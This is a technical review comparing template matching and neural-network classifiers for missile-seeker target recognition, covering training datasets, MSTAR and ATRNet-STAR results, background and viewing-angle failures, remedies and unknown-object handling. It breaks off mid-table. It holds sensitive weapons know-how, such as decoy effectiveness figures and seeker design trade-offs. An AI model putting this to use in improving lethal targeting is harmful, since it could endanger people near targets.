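People still make many decisions when designing a learned classifier. Kreucher identifies four things that determine whether a radar classifier works: the data, the network's layout, the augmentation, and how each image is prepared before it enters the network. One of his preparation methods keeps only the 400 brightest pixels and reduces them to six levels of brightness. Template matchers for radar images use much the same step.

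| What someone must settle | Rule-based seeker | Template matching | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | Limits on heat, length or other quantities | Stored signatures | Labels on example images |
| How much targets may vary | Width of the limits | Number of stored views | Variety of images and augmentation |
| How to process a reading | Measurements and tests | Similarity formula | Image preparation and network layout |
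| How to balance the two kinds of error | Position of the limits | Minimum score | Training objective and minimum score |
| Where the target profile is | List of limits | Signature library and minimum score | Weights, class list and minimum score |

A learned classifier's target profile is the set of all possible images that would score above the threshold for a target class. The weights define this set exactly, but nobody can determine the set by reading the weights. Developers can only run images through the network and see which ones score above the threshold.

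Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible images. If an image has 100 by 100 pixels and each pixel can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. A rule-based seeker with the same sensor can receive just as many images, but its rule describes in one sentence which ones it accepts.

The labels are the closest thing to a written statement of what the developers wanted. If the people labelling a set of images marked armoured ambulances as "armoured vehicle", the ambulances would be part of the intended target profile, though perhaps no design document would mention them. An investigator with access to the images could find that decision, but it would be much harder to find from the weights alone.

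### The same image gives the same answer

A seeker's classifier learns its weights from examples. Once those weights are fixed, it typically performs the same long series of multiplications, additions and comparisons on every image. If it receives the same image twice on the same hardware and software, it produces the same scores.

Training usually involves chance. The computer shuffles the images into random batches and alters them at random, so two training runs on the same data can end with different weights. Kreucher therefore trained each network 100 times and reported the average result and the spread. If two networks are trained on the same data, one might accept a particular bus as a target while the other rejects it. But once developers install one of them in a thousand missiles, all thousand have the same target profile.

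A seeker's output may change during an attack because its input changes. As the missile approaches, the target looks larger, the viewing angle shifts and the sensor noise varies, so the network might score a tank at 81% in one frame and 79% in the next. Template-matching scores can fluctuate in the same way.

A network with fixed weights does not learn from the targets it encounters. Its profile changes only if somebody retrains it and installs the new weights, much as an armed force might issue an updated library of signatures. But adding a template leaves the scores of the existing templates unchanged, while retraining can shift the network's scores for every kind of object, including kinds that the new images do not show.

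### Where the training images come from

Suitable military images are scarce in public collections. The largest set of real longwave infrared images of warships that Westlake found had 2,545 images, and it was not openly available. Filming at sea is expensive, and navies do not want others to know how their ships look in infrared. Westlake therefore generated 972,000 images from computer models of ships. He first trained the detector on COCO, a public collection of photographs with about 2.5 million labelled everyday objects, so that it began training on warships with general-purpose filters rather than random weights.

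Kreucher also trained networks on computer-generated images, using 806 radar images of ten types of military vehicle. He tested the networks on 539 real radar images from MSTAR, a public dataset from the 1990s. Generated images come with correct labels and can show a vehicle from any angle, but they contain only the variation that somebody thought to include.

Westlake notes that photographs from the internet are unlike what a missile's sensor records, because photographers tend to centre their subject, light it well and keep it in clear view. Combat footage is closer to the real conditions, and the war in Ukraine has produced a great deal of it. By December 2024, a non-profit system called OCHI had collected 2 million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews, according to The Japan Times (2024). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) also gives 2 million hours for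 a portal that Ukraine opened to allies in March 2026. Both convert the figure to 228 years, so Ritters may be repeating an old number.

Raw video is of little use for this kind of training until someone labels it, and a network cannot learn to tell an army truck from a farmer's truck if both are labelled "truck". *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in August 2026, describes a set of 5 million labelled frames on the Avengers Labs platform. Most of the frames come from DELTA, a Ukrainian combat information system. They show tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. The ministry lists no civilian vehicles, although the full set of labels may include them.

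The frames are also less varied than their number suggests. Ukraine's defence minister said that millions of labelled images came from tens of thousands of combat flights (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight would supply an average of 100, many of them nearly identical. The ministry says that a system trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of enemy targets in drone video, but it gives no false-alarm rate and does not explain how it counted missed targets.

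For example, the documentation for *Z-FPV-v1*, a small dataset of attack drones from social-media footage, says that annotators drew boxes around the drones by hand in a few frames and used tracking software to fill in the frames between. They then corrected the results and checked one another's work. If a box drifts off the drone and nobody notices, the network trains on a wrong label.

Other collections cover different targets and sensors. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, another Ukrainian announcement, describes visual and thermal images of enemy drones for training interceptors. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry has opened its own database of drone footage to more than 40 organisations and written a standard scheme for classifying the data. The people who write such a scheme help decide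 what the resulting weapons can tell apart.

Outsiders can seldom examine this training data. The American company Enabled Intelligence offers more than half a million hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine, but its chief executive would not disclose the sources to DefenseScoop (*Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, 2026). Ukraine will let up to 12 British defence companies train models on the Avengers data without the footage leaving its protected system (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026). This protects military secrets, but a government that buys a seeker built this way might receive the model's weights without seeing the images used to train it.

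## Accuracy of both methods on the same task

The easiest way to test whether a learned classifier is more accurate than a template matcher is to train both on the same images and have them classify the same targets. Few published studies do this. Most compare one network with another, or compare a new network's score with an older method's score on different images.

Masarik and colleagues ran one of the more direct comparisons, with ten types of military vehicle. They gave both methods only simulated radar images, which showed each vehicle at every degree of rotation, and then tested them on real radar images from the MSTAR dataset. Template matching named the right vehicle about 79% of the time, and a neural network that starts out as a set of templates did so about 92% of the time.

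Learning may account for only part of the gap in accuracy. The network also used an estimate of which way each vehicle pointed, while the template matcher, as Masarik and colleagues describe it, compared each image with every template. If the matcher had used the angle too, it could have ruled out some false matches.

A second network estimated that angle, and it was also more accurate than a conventional, hand-designed method. The conventional method looks for the direction of the strongest straight edge in the image. It came within 10 degrees of the true angle in 84.4% of the MSTAR images, compared with 96.3% for the network, and did especially badly on vehicles without a prominent edge.

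### Scores on the standard radar test

On the usual MSTAR test, where the training images are also real, the same vehicle classifier scores 99.3%. Masarik and colleagues attach little importance to this score because nearly any reasonable method should do about as well. The same radar recorded the training images at 17 degrees above the horizontal and the test images at 15 degrees, on successive flights. Both sets show the same individual vehicles on the same patches of ground, and a classifier can get more than 70% right from the ground alone.

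According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), expert-designed features dominated the field from the 1990s to the 2010s, and the release of MSTAR in 1996 gave researchers a common way to compare them. Researchers still use MSTAR. *A Generalized Deep Non-negative Matrix Factorization Approach for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes training mainly on the 17-degree images and testing on the 15-degree ones. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger dataset, identifies outdated data and a lack of standard benchmarks as obstacles to progress.

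*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) collected MSTAR results for both types of method. The strongest alternative to neural networks was sparse representation, which is related to template matching. It approximates a new image by combining a few stored training images, then selects the vehicle type whose images give the closest approximation.

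Networks were about 4 percentage points more accurate than this method on a ten-vehicle test that included several versions of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. On an easier test with one version of each vehicle, the lead was 0.7 points, or about 17 of the 2,425 test images. The studies cropped their images to different sizes, so some classifiers were given more of the background than others, and this difference could easily account for a lead of 17 images.

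### Results under changed conditions

The survey's results are less favourable to networks when the radar looks down more steeply. In the most common test of this kind, researchers train a classifier on three vehicles at 17 degrees and test it at 30 and 45 degrees. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf put the average accuracy at about 98% at 30 degrees but only 76% at 45 degrees, where guessing would get 33%. The best method at 45 degrees, which was not a neural network, reached 91.7%, while a convolutional network with extra artificial training views reached 74.5%. Very few networks were tested this way, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer one could do.

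The survey attributes the strength of sparse representation here to the way the method shrinks each image, which smooths out small reflections that change with the viewing angle. The resulting loss of detail also makes the method less accurate at recognising different versions of one tank.

Other changes favoured the networks. A network did best when the test included versions of the BMP-2 that were missing from the training images. Another scored 100% as the radar's resolution varied between 0.3 and 0.7 metres, while most methods got around 95%. When researchers added artificial noise, a method combining sparse representation with a model of the vehicle's strongest reflections did best, but the leading methods were nearly level. How well an older method holds up may therefore depend on the kind of change.

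### How much training data each method needs

Deep-learning networks are less accurate when trained on few examples. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) lists MSTAR results for training sets of different sizes. The accuracy of one deep convolutional network rises from 77.86% to 95.54% as the number of training images grows. A template matcher can start with a single stored view of each vehicle, but it will then recognise little beyond those views.

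A shortage of real images does not clearly favor template matching, because both methods can use simulated images. Sandia, an American national laboratory, builds the templates for its radar identifier entirely from computer models, which it describes as a quick, cheap way to add targets. Masarik and colleagues also had only simulated images to train their network, and it still beat the templates. Template matching has a clearer advantage when nobody can produce enough real or simulated images, for example because there is no good computer model of the vehicle.

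### Infrared seekers for attacking ships

Westlake's doctoral thesis is the fullest public account of both methods in missile seekers. It reviews older infrared methods and trains a modern network, but never compares them on the same images.

The best older ship detector in the review separates bright shapes from the sea, takes six measurements of each shape and uses a small neural network to label it "ship" or "decoy". In a simulator, it was 99.3% effective against ordinary decoys, but 42% effective once researchers optimised the decoys' brightness and launch conditions. Westlake mainly blames the hand-designed step that separates shapes by brightness. If two ships overlap, this step merges them into one odd shape, which the network may reject as a decoy.

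The older classifier that uses 36 shape measurements needed only 6,884 ship silhouettes for training. It averaged 94% accuracy on five types of naval vessel in simulation, although it mistook 19% of minesweepers for patrol ships. In 2017, researchers fed features from a convolutional network to a conventional classifier and got worse results than with hand-designed features. They suspected that they had too little training data and that resizing had damaged the images.

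Westlake trained his own network, the YOLOv3 detector, on simulated ships. He tested it on 940 real infrared frames of one frigate leaving the naval base at Devonport, with buildings behind it and a buoy and rocks in front. He reports an F-score, which combines the share of detections that are correct (precision) with the share of ships that the network finds (recall):

F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

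In Westlake's first result, the detector found the ship in only 11% of frames but raised no false alarms, which gives an F-score of 2 × 1 × 0.11 / 1.11, or about 0.198.

| Training images | Precision | Recall | Best F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ships only | 100% | 11.0% | 0.198 |
| Simulated ships with varied sea, sky and background | 100% | 69.2% | 0.818 |
| The same, plus 8,343 adjusted photographs of ships | 98.6% | 90.7% | 0.945 |

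The number of simulated ships stayed the same, so the improvement came from more varied surroundings and the photographs. The network often classified the frigate as a destroyer, but never as a ferry. Its training data included no ships of the frigate's class.

The score of 0.945 probably overstates the network's performance. Westlake adjusted the brightness and contrast of the photographs to match the 940 test frames, and without this step the photographs barely raised the best score. He also used those frames to find when in training the network did best. In the run that peaked at 0.818, the score had dropped to 0.667 by the end of training, and a developer without the test frames would not have known when to stop.

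Older methods can also do much worse on real images than on simulated ones. Westlake cites a ship recogniser from the early 2000s whose F-score fell from 0.87 on simulated silhouettes to 0.70 on real examples. A fair comparison would test this recogniser and YOLOv3 on the same real footage.

*Deep Learning Techniques for Missile Seeker Automatic Target Recognition* (Westlake, 2020), a poster about the project, listed better performance against decoys and clutter as an aim. The Devonport footage had plenty of clutter but no decoys, and the thesis lists adding decoys to the training images as future work. The thesis's prediction that learned seekers will be "impervious to confusion by soft-kill countermeasures", such as flares, is therefore untested.

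### Accuracy against computing power

Westlake also compared the speed of YOLOv3 with that of Mask R-CNN, a network that first proposes regions of an image and then examines each one. On near-infrared video of civilian ships, Mask R-CNN had a best F-score of about 0.877, against 0.850 for YOLOv3, but it processed 7.5 frames per second, while YOLOv3 processed 24. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would travel 40 metres between frames with Mask R-CNN and 12.5 metres with YOLOv3. Westlake then trained YOLOv3 on visible-light images as well, with separate early layers for each kind of image, and its F-score rose to 0.879 with no significant loss of speed.

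Sandia has compared networks with its own template method, multinomial pattern matching. This method sorts each pixel into one of a few brightness bins. Its template holds a number for every bin at every pixel, and the match score is the sum of the numbers for the bins that the new image's pixels fall into. *Multinomial pattern matching revisited* (2015) explains that the bins make the method less sensitive to exact brightness, which in radar images can vary a lot with a small change in viewing angle.

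Vineyard, Kagie and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Approaches for Enabling Automatic Target Recognition*, used this method as the baseline for more than 50 neural network models. Their MSTAR data had 2,747 training images and 3,203 test images. They also used SAMPLE, which pairs simulated images with real ones, to train on the simulated images and test on the real ones. They report state-of-the-art accuracy, and they also measured each network's size and its speed on a graphics processor. Some of the networks were designed for smartphones and replace the usual filtering step with one that needs 9 to 25 times fewer operations. Sandia News describes a larger effort that assessed thousands of networks for accuracy and speed.

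One of Masarik and colleagues' networks, which separates vehicles from clutter, has about 3.5 million weights and needs roughly 1.6 billion multiplications per image, based on its published layout. A template matcher with 720 templates, each reduced to its 400 brightest pixels, would need about 288 million multiplications to try them all at 1,000 positions. That is less than a fifth as many, although the two do different jobs.

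*Performance-complexity tradeoffs for several approaches to ATR from SAR images* describes running several statistical classifiers on the same radar images with stored databases of different sizes. With these older methods too, a designer can save memory by storing fewer views, but the classifier then makes more mistakes. Cheap hardware therefore does not automatically favour templates, especially since some networks are now small enough for a phone.

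### Tests with a closed list of targets

In nearly all of the MSTAR comparisons, every test image shows a vehicle from the training list. A score of 92% means that the classifier usually picks the right vehicle from a list of ten when the list always contains the answer. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would mistake a farm tractor for a target. MSTAR does include a decoy object, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf note that the vast majority of studies leave it out. They add that researchers know all the test images in advance and can tune their methods to them.

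Vineyard and colleagues replaced softmax, which divides 100% among the classes, with a separate yes-or-no output for each vehicle. This worked at least as well on MSTAR. In principle, all ten outputs could be low for an unfamiliar object, but the researchers still took the highest score as the answer. That was reasonable because every object in the test was one of the ten vehicles.

There is much less evidence about false alarms. In one field image, the hand-set rule of Masarik and colleagues marked four vehicles but also five places in the trees. Their neural network kept the four vehicles and rejected the other five detections. For people near a target, this kind of improvement would matter most, but the evidence for it is a single image.

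Overall accuracy, like the usual training loss, treats all mistakes alike. The ten MSTAR vehicles include the T-62 and T-72 tanks and a bulldozer. Confusing the two tanks counts the same as calling the bulldozer a tank, so the rise from 79% to 92% does not by itself show which kind of mistake became rarer.

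## Experiments on backgrounds, viewing angles and new scenes

If every training image of one tank shows the same field, a classifier can learn to identify the tank from the field alone. The field is then a spurious feature, a cue that appears with the right answer in the training data but is not part of the target. A test will not expose this if its images show the same field, so researchers change the background or the viewing angle and measure how much accuracy the classifier loses.

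### Blanking out the vehicle

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, ran such experiments on two sets of radar images. MSTAR shows ten military vehicles on grassland. *ATRNet-STAR*, which China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, in a city, a factory and woodland, and on sandstone and bare soil. A contractor collected its images with a radar on a drone.

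Each image is 128 pixels square. Shaya centred a smaller square on the vehicle and trained separate networks on full images, on images with everything inside the square set to zero, and on only the contents of the square. Each network's test images were prepared the same way as its training images, so black squares appeared in a network's test only if they had also appeared in its training.

The square could itself reveal the type of vehicle, since a tightly fitted square would be larger for a truck. Shaya therefore used the same size for every vehicle in a comparison, and adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so that a hidden vehicle could not affect the brightness of the rest. The ATRNet-STAR vehicles are not always in the middle of the image, so the square's position could also reveal the type. Another set of networks, given only a map of that position and no radar image,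 scored 5.2%, against 2.5% for guessing, so the position revealed very little.

| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

These figures are averages over three training runs of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The MSTAR result with the vehicle blanked out is striking because only a border 16 pixels wide remained. Leaving more ground visible raised the result only to 74.9%, so the useful information was spread throughout the background.

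A square mask may leave the tip of a long radar shadow in view, which would make the ground look more informative than it is. In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed both the vehicle and its shadow, and their network still scored over 40%, according to Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*.

The table shows that the background contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but a network trained on full MSTAR images may not use that information, because the vehicle alone is enough for 98.5% accuracy.

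### What a network uses when it has the whole image

Researchers can test which parts of an image a network relies on by training it on full images and altering only the test images. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues did this in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, using a network that scored 98% on MSTAR. Its accuracy fell to 27% when they hid the vehicles, 33% when they hid the background clutter, and 65% when they hid the shadows.

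Accuracy varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised 99% of the ZSU anti-aircraft vehicles from the vehicle alone. For the BTR-70 troop carrier, it recognised 6% from the vehicle alone and 70% from the clutter alone. It also recognised 97% of the ZIL trucks from the clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may have been its default output in uncertain cases.

Black patches were new to this network, so some of the loss may come from the patches themselves. Peng and colleagues made a more realistic change by keeping the pixels of the vehicle and its shadow and replacing the ground with real ground that the same radar had recorded elsewhere. Six networks that had scored between 96% and 98% lost between 48 and 73 percentage points, and the worst fell to about 23%.

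The same networks also lost between 24 and 73 points when Peng and colleagues kept the original ground but made its signal 3 decibels stronger or weaker, which doubles or halves its power relative to the vehicle. Rain or taller grass could plausibly cause such changes.

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues measured how much each part of the image contributes to the network's score for the correct vehicle. They used the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose the score is 0 for a blank image, 4 with only the vehicle, 2 with only the ground and 10 with both. The vehicle adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes after the ground, an average of 6. The ground adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the vehicle, an average of 4. In this example,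 the vehicle therefore accounts for 60% of the score and the ground for 40%.

Li and colleagues divided images into vehicle, shadow and ground clutter, and found that clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the score in eight networks. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a developer choosing among the eight by test accuracy would have picked the one that relied most on clutter.

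### How far the fault lies in the data

This weakness predates the use of deep learning in the field. Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter identical in the training and test images. According to Shaya, they warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), Dong, Han and colleagues say that deep learning was first applied to this problem in 2016.

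A template matcher could make the same mistake. An MSTAR vehicle measures roughly 40 by 40 pixels, or 1,600 of the 16,384 pixels in the image. If a template stores the whole image, about 90% of its pixels are ground or shadow. A patch of grass that appears in both the template and the test image can then raise the match score for the right vehicle.

Li and colleagues looked for the cues in the MSTAR data and found that the ratio of a vehicle's brightness to its background's brightness differs between vehicle types, with similar differences in the training and test images. When they rescaled the backgrounds to even out this ratio, the clutter's share of the score fell, so brightness was one of the cues. But networks with many weights still used the texture of the ground, which rescaling had not changed.

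*Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in a widely used set of MSTAR display images. In some of them, the ground around the BRDM-2 scout car was much brighter than the ground around the 2S1 howitzer. A network scored 97.2%, but only 65.3% after the researchers evened out the contrast in the test images. When they evened out the training images too, it scored 88.5%, so nearly 9 points of the original score apparently came from the way the images had been processed.

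The false cue comes from the data, and both older and newer methods can use it. The methods differ in how easily a developer can prevent this. An engineer who builds templates can cut out the ground and look at the templates to confirm that it is gone. Matchers that keep only the brightest pixels also discard most of the grass, though they could keep a bright wall or tree. Developers can crop a network's training images too, but they first have to suspect a problem, because training selects the cues automatically and the usual test score stays high.

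### A change of scene

ATRNet-STAR has an official test in which networks train on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then classify vehicles in city, factory and woodland scenes. In Shaya's experiment, accuracy fell from 96.8% on unused images of the training scenes to 22.8% on the new scenes. When networks were trained with the vehicle blanked out, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 6.9%, so the cues in the ground were almost useless in the new scenes. Networks trained on the vehicle alone reached 30.8% there, so the background had made the full-image networks less accurate.

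The background explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Accuracy dropped by 74 points, and removing the background recovered 8 of them. The background's true effect may be larger, because the "vehicle only" images still contained some of it. The visible square measured 80 by 80 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square usually lay outside the box.

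The new scenes also change the radar image of the vehicle. In the factory, buildings and roadside trees can cast radar shadows over it, and in woodland, echoes from nearby trees can overlap with the vehicle's. These effects would also apply to older methods. All ten classifiers in the official test were neural networks, with scores between 12.9% and 33.6%, so the test gives no evidence that template matching would do better.

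The test is also harder than telling a tank from a bus, because 13 of its 40 types are cars and mistaking one type of car for another counts as an error. A network that scored 22.8% might still distinguish cars from trucks fairly well, a distinction that would matter more for a weapon.

*ATRNet-STAR* reports official results for several other changes. SARATR-X, in the last column, is a radar foundation model. It learned general features from about 180,000 radar images before developers adapted it to this task.

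| What differs between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Steepness of the view | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Direction from which the radar views the vehicle | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Scene | 16.5% | 19.5% |

The training sets range from about 68,000 images for the random split to fewer than 20,000 for the scene test, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, changing the radar's frequency band hurt recognition far less than moving the radar or the vehicle.

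Shaya found that SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, was better than ConvNeXt at identifying vehicles from the ground around them in all three training runs, although one might expect such a model to ignore the ground. With the vehicles blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, while ConvNeXt scored 73.3% and 63.3%. On full images of familiar scenes, the two models were about equally accurate.

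The way SARATR-X first learned may explain this, though Shaya has not tested the idea. It had to fill in hidden parts of radar images, which may teach a network a great deal about the texture of terrain. In the new scenes it scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone, both lower than ConvNeXt's scores. The official results rank the two networks the other way round, so the ranking probably depends on how developers train them. In both sets of results, radar pretraining did not solve the problem.

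### A change of viewing angle

The depression angle is how steeply the radar looks down, measured from the horizontal. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* notes that both the vehicle and its shadow distort as this angle changes. The size of the effect follows from geometry. On flat ground:

shadow length = height / tan(depression angle)

A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 9.3 metres long at 15 degrees, 4.3 metres at 30 degrees, 2.5 metres at 45 degrees and 1.4 metres at 60 degrees. High points on the vehicle also appear shifted towards the radar, an effect called layover. On a map of the ground, the shift equals the point's height multiplied by the tangent of the angle, so the top of the vehicle shifts by 0.7 metres at 15 degrees and 4.3 metres at 60 degrees.

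ATRNet-STAR contains images at these four angles. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of them and tested each network at the angles left out of its training. Every network got 230 images of each vehicle type, however many angles they came from. Average accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained and checked at a single angle scored between 83% and 89%.

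Accuracy varied widely around the averages, from 37% to 73% at a gap of 15 degrees. Images at 60 degrees were the hardest, and no network trained without them got more than 41.6% of them right. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the strongest reflections change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows, whose length changes most between 15 and 30 degrees.

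Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. A network trained only on images at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. Replacing half of those images with images at 60 degrees, so that the training angles lay on both sides of the test angle, gave 71.3%. Replacing half with images at 15 degrees gave 63.9%, because the new images were farther from the test angle than the useful ones they replaced.

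More images from the same angle can close only part of the gap. Shaya's ConvNeXt, trained on 8,280 images at 15 degrees, scored 54.6%, 41.0% and 22.4% at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The official ConvNeXt, trained on 24,361 images at 15 degrees, scored 63.2%, 45.1% and 21.3%. With roughly three times as many images, the score was about 9 points higher at 30 degrees and no higher at 60 degrees, although the two experiments also trained their networks differently.

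Changes in viewing angle were less of a problem in the MSTAR tests described earlier, at least up to 30 degrees. But those tests involved telling apart only three vehicle types, while ATRNet-STAR has 40.

Viewing angle also affects older methods. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf rate visible-light, infrared and radar images as all dependent on the target's pose. But an engineer can list the views missing from a template library, and developers can do the same for a network if they record the angles in its training images.

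Software could use that record as a simple safeguard by comparing the radar's angle, which is normally known, with the nearest training angle for each vehicle type. Shaya recommends passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A missile without a radio link can't do this, but its designers could make it reject the target or approach from a more familiar angle.

### When only some vehicles have the missing view

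Collections of military images are likely to include many views of some vehicles and few of others. Shaya simulated this by using images from two angles for 30 vehicle types and from only one angle for the other ten. Every type still had 230 images in total. Shaya ran the experiment four times with different groups of ten, so that every type lacked the second angle once.

| Training angle of the ten types | Test angle | Accuracy on them if no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on them if the other 30 types do |
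|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

The network became worse at recognising these ten types when the other 30 had training images at the test angle, although each type's total number of images was unchanged. In the last row, it labelled 89.5% of the ten types' images as one of the other 30, compared with 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to associate the steep view with those 30 types, because only they had appeared at 60 degrees in training.

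A routine test could easily miss this partial-library effect, because the network got 68.6% of the 30 better-known types right at 60 degrees and would seem fairly competent at that angle. Developers might have steep images of enemy tanks but only shallow images of buses. If the effect carried over, the classifier would then be more likely to mistake a bus seen from above for a tank than if it had been trained on no steep images at all. This can happen even though "bus" is one of its classes, so it is a separate problem from objects that the classifier was never shown.

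Template matching might have a similar problem, since a steep view of a bus could resemble a steep template of a tank more than a shallow template of a bus. Shaya tested only networks, so the size of the effect for templates is unknown.

### Simulated images and other sensors

Simulation can supply missing views, and it also removes the background shared by training and test images. A network trained on computer-generated vehicles cannot learn to identify a vehicle by the patch of grass where the real one stood. A good score on real images after training on simulated ones is therefore stronger evidence of vehicle recognition than 99% on the usual MSTAR test.

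The SAMPLE dataset pairs simulated images with real ones, but the backgrounds are noticeably fainter in the simulated images. Geng and colleagues made three versions of each of the 806 simulated training images, varying the contrast between vehicle and ground. This raised accuracy on real images by about 5 percentage points on average across four networks and several mixtures of training data. The best network scored 94.5% when trained only on simulated images.

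The same network scored 98.1% when 5% of the training images were real and 98.9% when 10% were. The real images probably taught it details that the simulation lacked. They may also have reintroduced some of the ground shared by the training and test images, and this test cannot separate the two effects.

Geng and colleagues also used real images to calculate how a vehicle would look from slightly different directions. With only 136 real images of five vehicle types, two small networks scored between 60% and 80%. Adding the calculated views raised their scores to between 95% and 98%. These views were within 1 degree of a real one, so the method fills small gaps, but the results are little evidence of how it would handle a change of 15 degrees.

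There is less evidence of this kind for infrared and visible-light seekers. Westlake's infrared work comes closest to a controlled experiment. His network found the real frigate far more often after he varied the surroundings of the simulated ships. Belloni and colleagues cite a well-known example from ordinary photographs, of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow or grass around them. Both examples suggest that the problem is not confined to radar, but neither shows how large it would be for vehicles seen by a heat-seeking missile.

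Developers of camera-based seekers have an advantage in training data. Geng and colleagues point out that public photograph collections contain millions of images of objects in many places and kinds of light, whereas labelled radar images are scarce. But a network can still learn a false cue if all its pictures of one military vehicle were taken on the same front or in the same season.

### How much the remedies help

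The simplest remedy is to vary the background during training. Geng and colleagues cut 175 pieces of real radar background, including trees, roads and small buildings, and divided them between training and testing so that no test background appeared in training. Networks trained on the original images scored between 50% and 60% on test vehicles with new backgrounds. Training with varied backgrounds raised this to over 90%. Giving each training vehicle two backgrounds brought accuracy almost back to its original level.

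Peng and colleagues go further and penalise a network for reacting to the background. They pair each training image with a copy whose ground is blank or filled with random noise, then minimise:

total loss = ½ × (loss on the original + loss on the copy) + λ × difference in features

The features are the outputs of the last layer of filters, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The last term grows if the network responds differently to the same vehicle on different ground. The method needs an outline of each vehicle and its shadow during training, but not during use.

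With this training, networks that had lost 48 to 73 points of accuracy on new ground lost less than 5. Most of the gain came from the altered copies, since removing the penalty lowered accuracy on new ground by only a little over 4 points. When the original ground became stronger relative to the vehicle, three of the six networks still lost between 17 and 22 points.

Dong and colleagues add a second network that learns which features to strengthen and which to suppress. It raised accuracy on the standard MSTAR test by 0.9 to 5.8 points, depending on the original network. It also raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.4% in a test where the depression angle changed from 17 to 30 degrees, and from 90.9% to 94.0% on unfamiliar versions of the T-72 tank. These tests kept MSTAR's own backgrounds, so the higher scores do not establish that the networks had stopped using them.

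| Remedy | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied backgrounds in training | New ground behind MSTAR vehicles | 50–60% | Over 90% |
| Altered copies and a penalty | New ground behind MSTAR vehicles | Loss of 48–73 points | Loss of less than 5 points |
| Second network to reweight features | Standard MSTAR | 91.5–98.4% | 95.6–99.2% |
| Cropping to the vehicle | New ATRNet-STAR scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% |

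The largest gains come from the most artificial tests. Pasting new ground behind an MSTAR vehicle leaves the vehicle's own echoes intact, with no tree in front of it and no building casting a shadow over it. In the ATRNet-STAR scenes, where trees and buildings do obscure vehicles, cropping recovered only 8 points of accuracy in new scenes and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in familiar ones. The most accurate network in the official scene test, which also learns to outline the vehicle during training, identified only about a third of the vehicles correctly.

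## Objects the classifier was never shown, and how far its confidence can be trusted

In nearly all the tests described so far, the object's correct class was among those the classifier could choose. A seeker flying over farmland may also encounter a tractor, which belongs to none of those classes. Without open-set recognition, which lets a classifier label an object as "none of the known classes", the seeker may have to classify the tractor as a tank, a truck or a bus.

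### Why the tractor gets a name from the list

Traditional classifiers have to put every input into one of their trained classes, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out. Because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, two very different objects can get the same share for "tank":

| Object | Scores | Powers of e | Sum | Tank's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
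| A | 4, 2, 1 | 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 | 64.7 | 84% |
| B | −4, −6, −7 | 0.0183, 0.0025, 0.0009 | 0.0217 | 84% |

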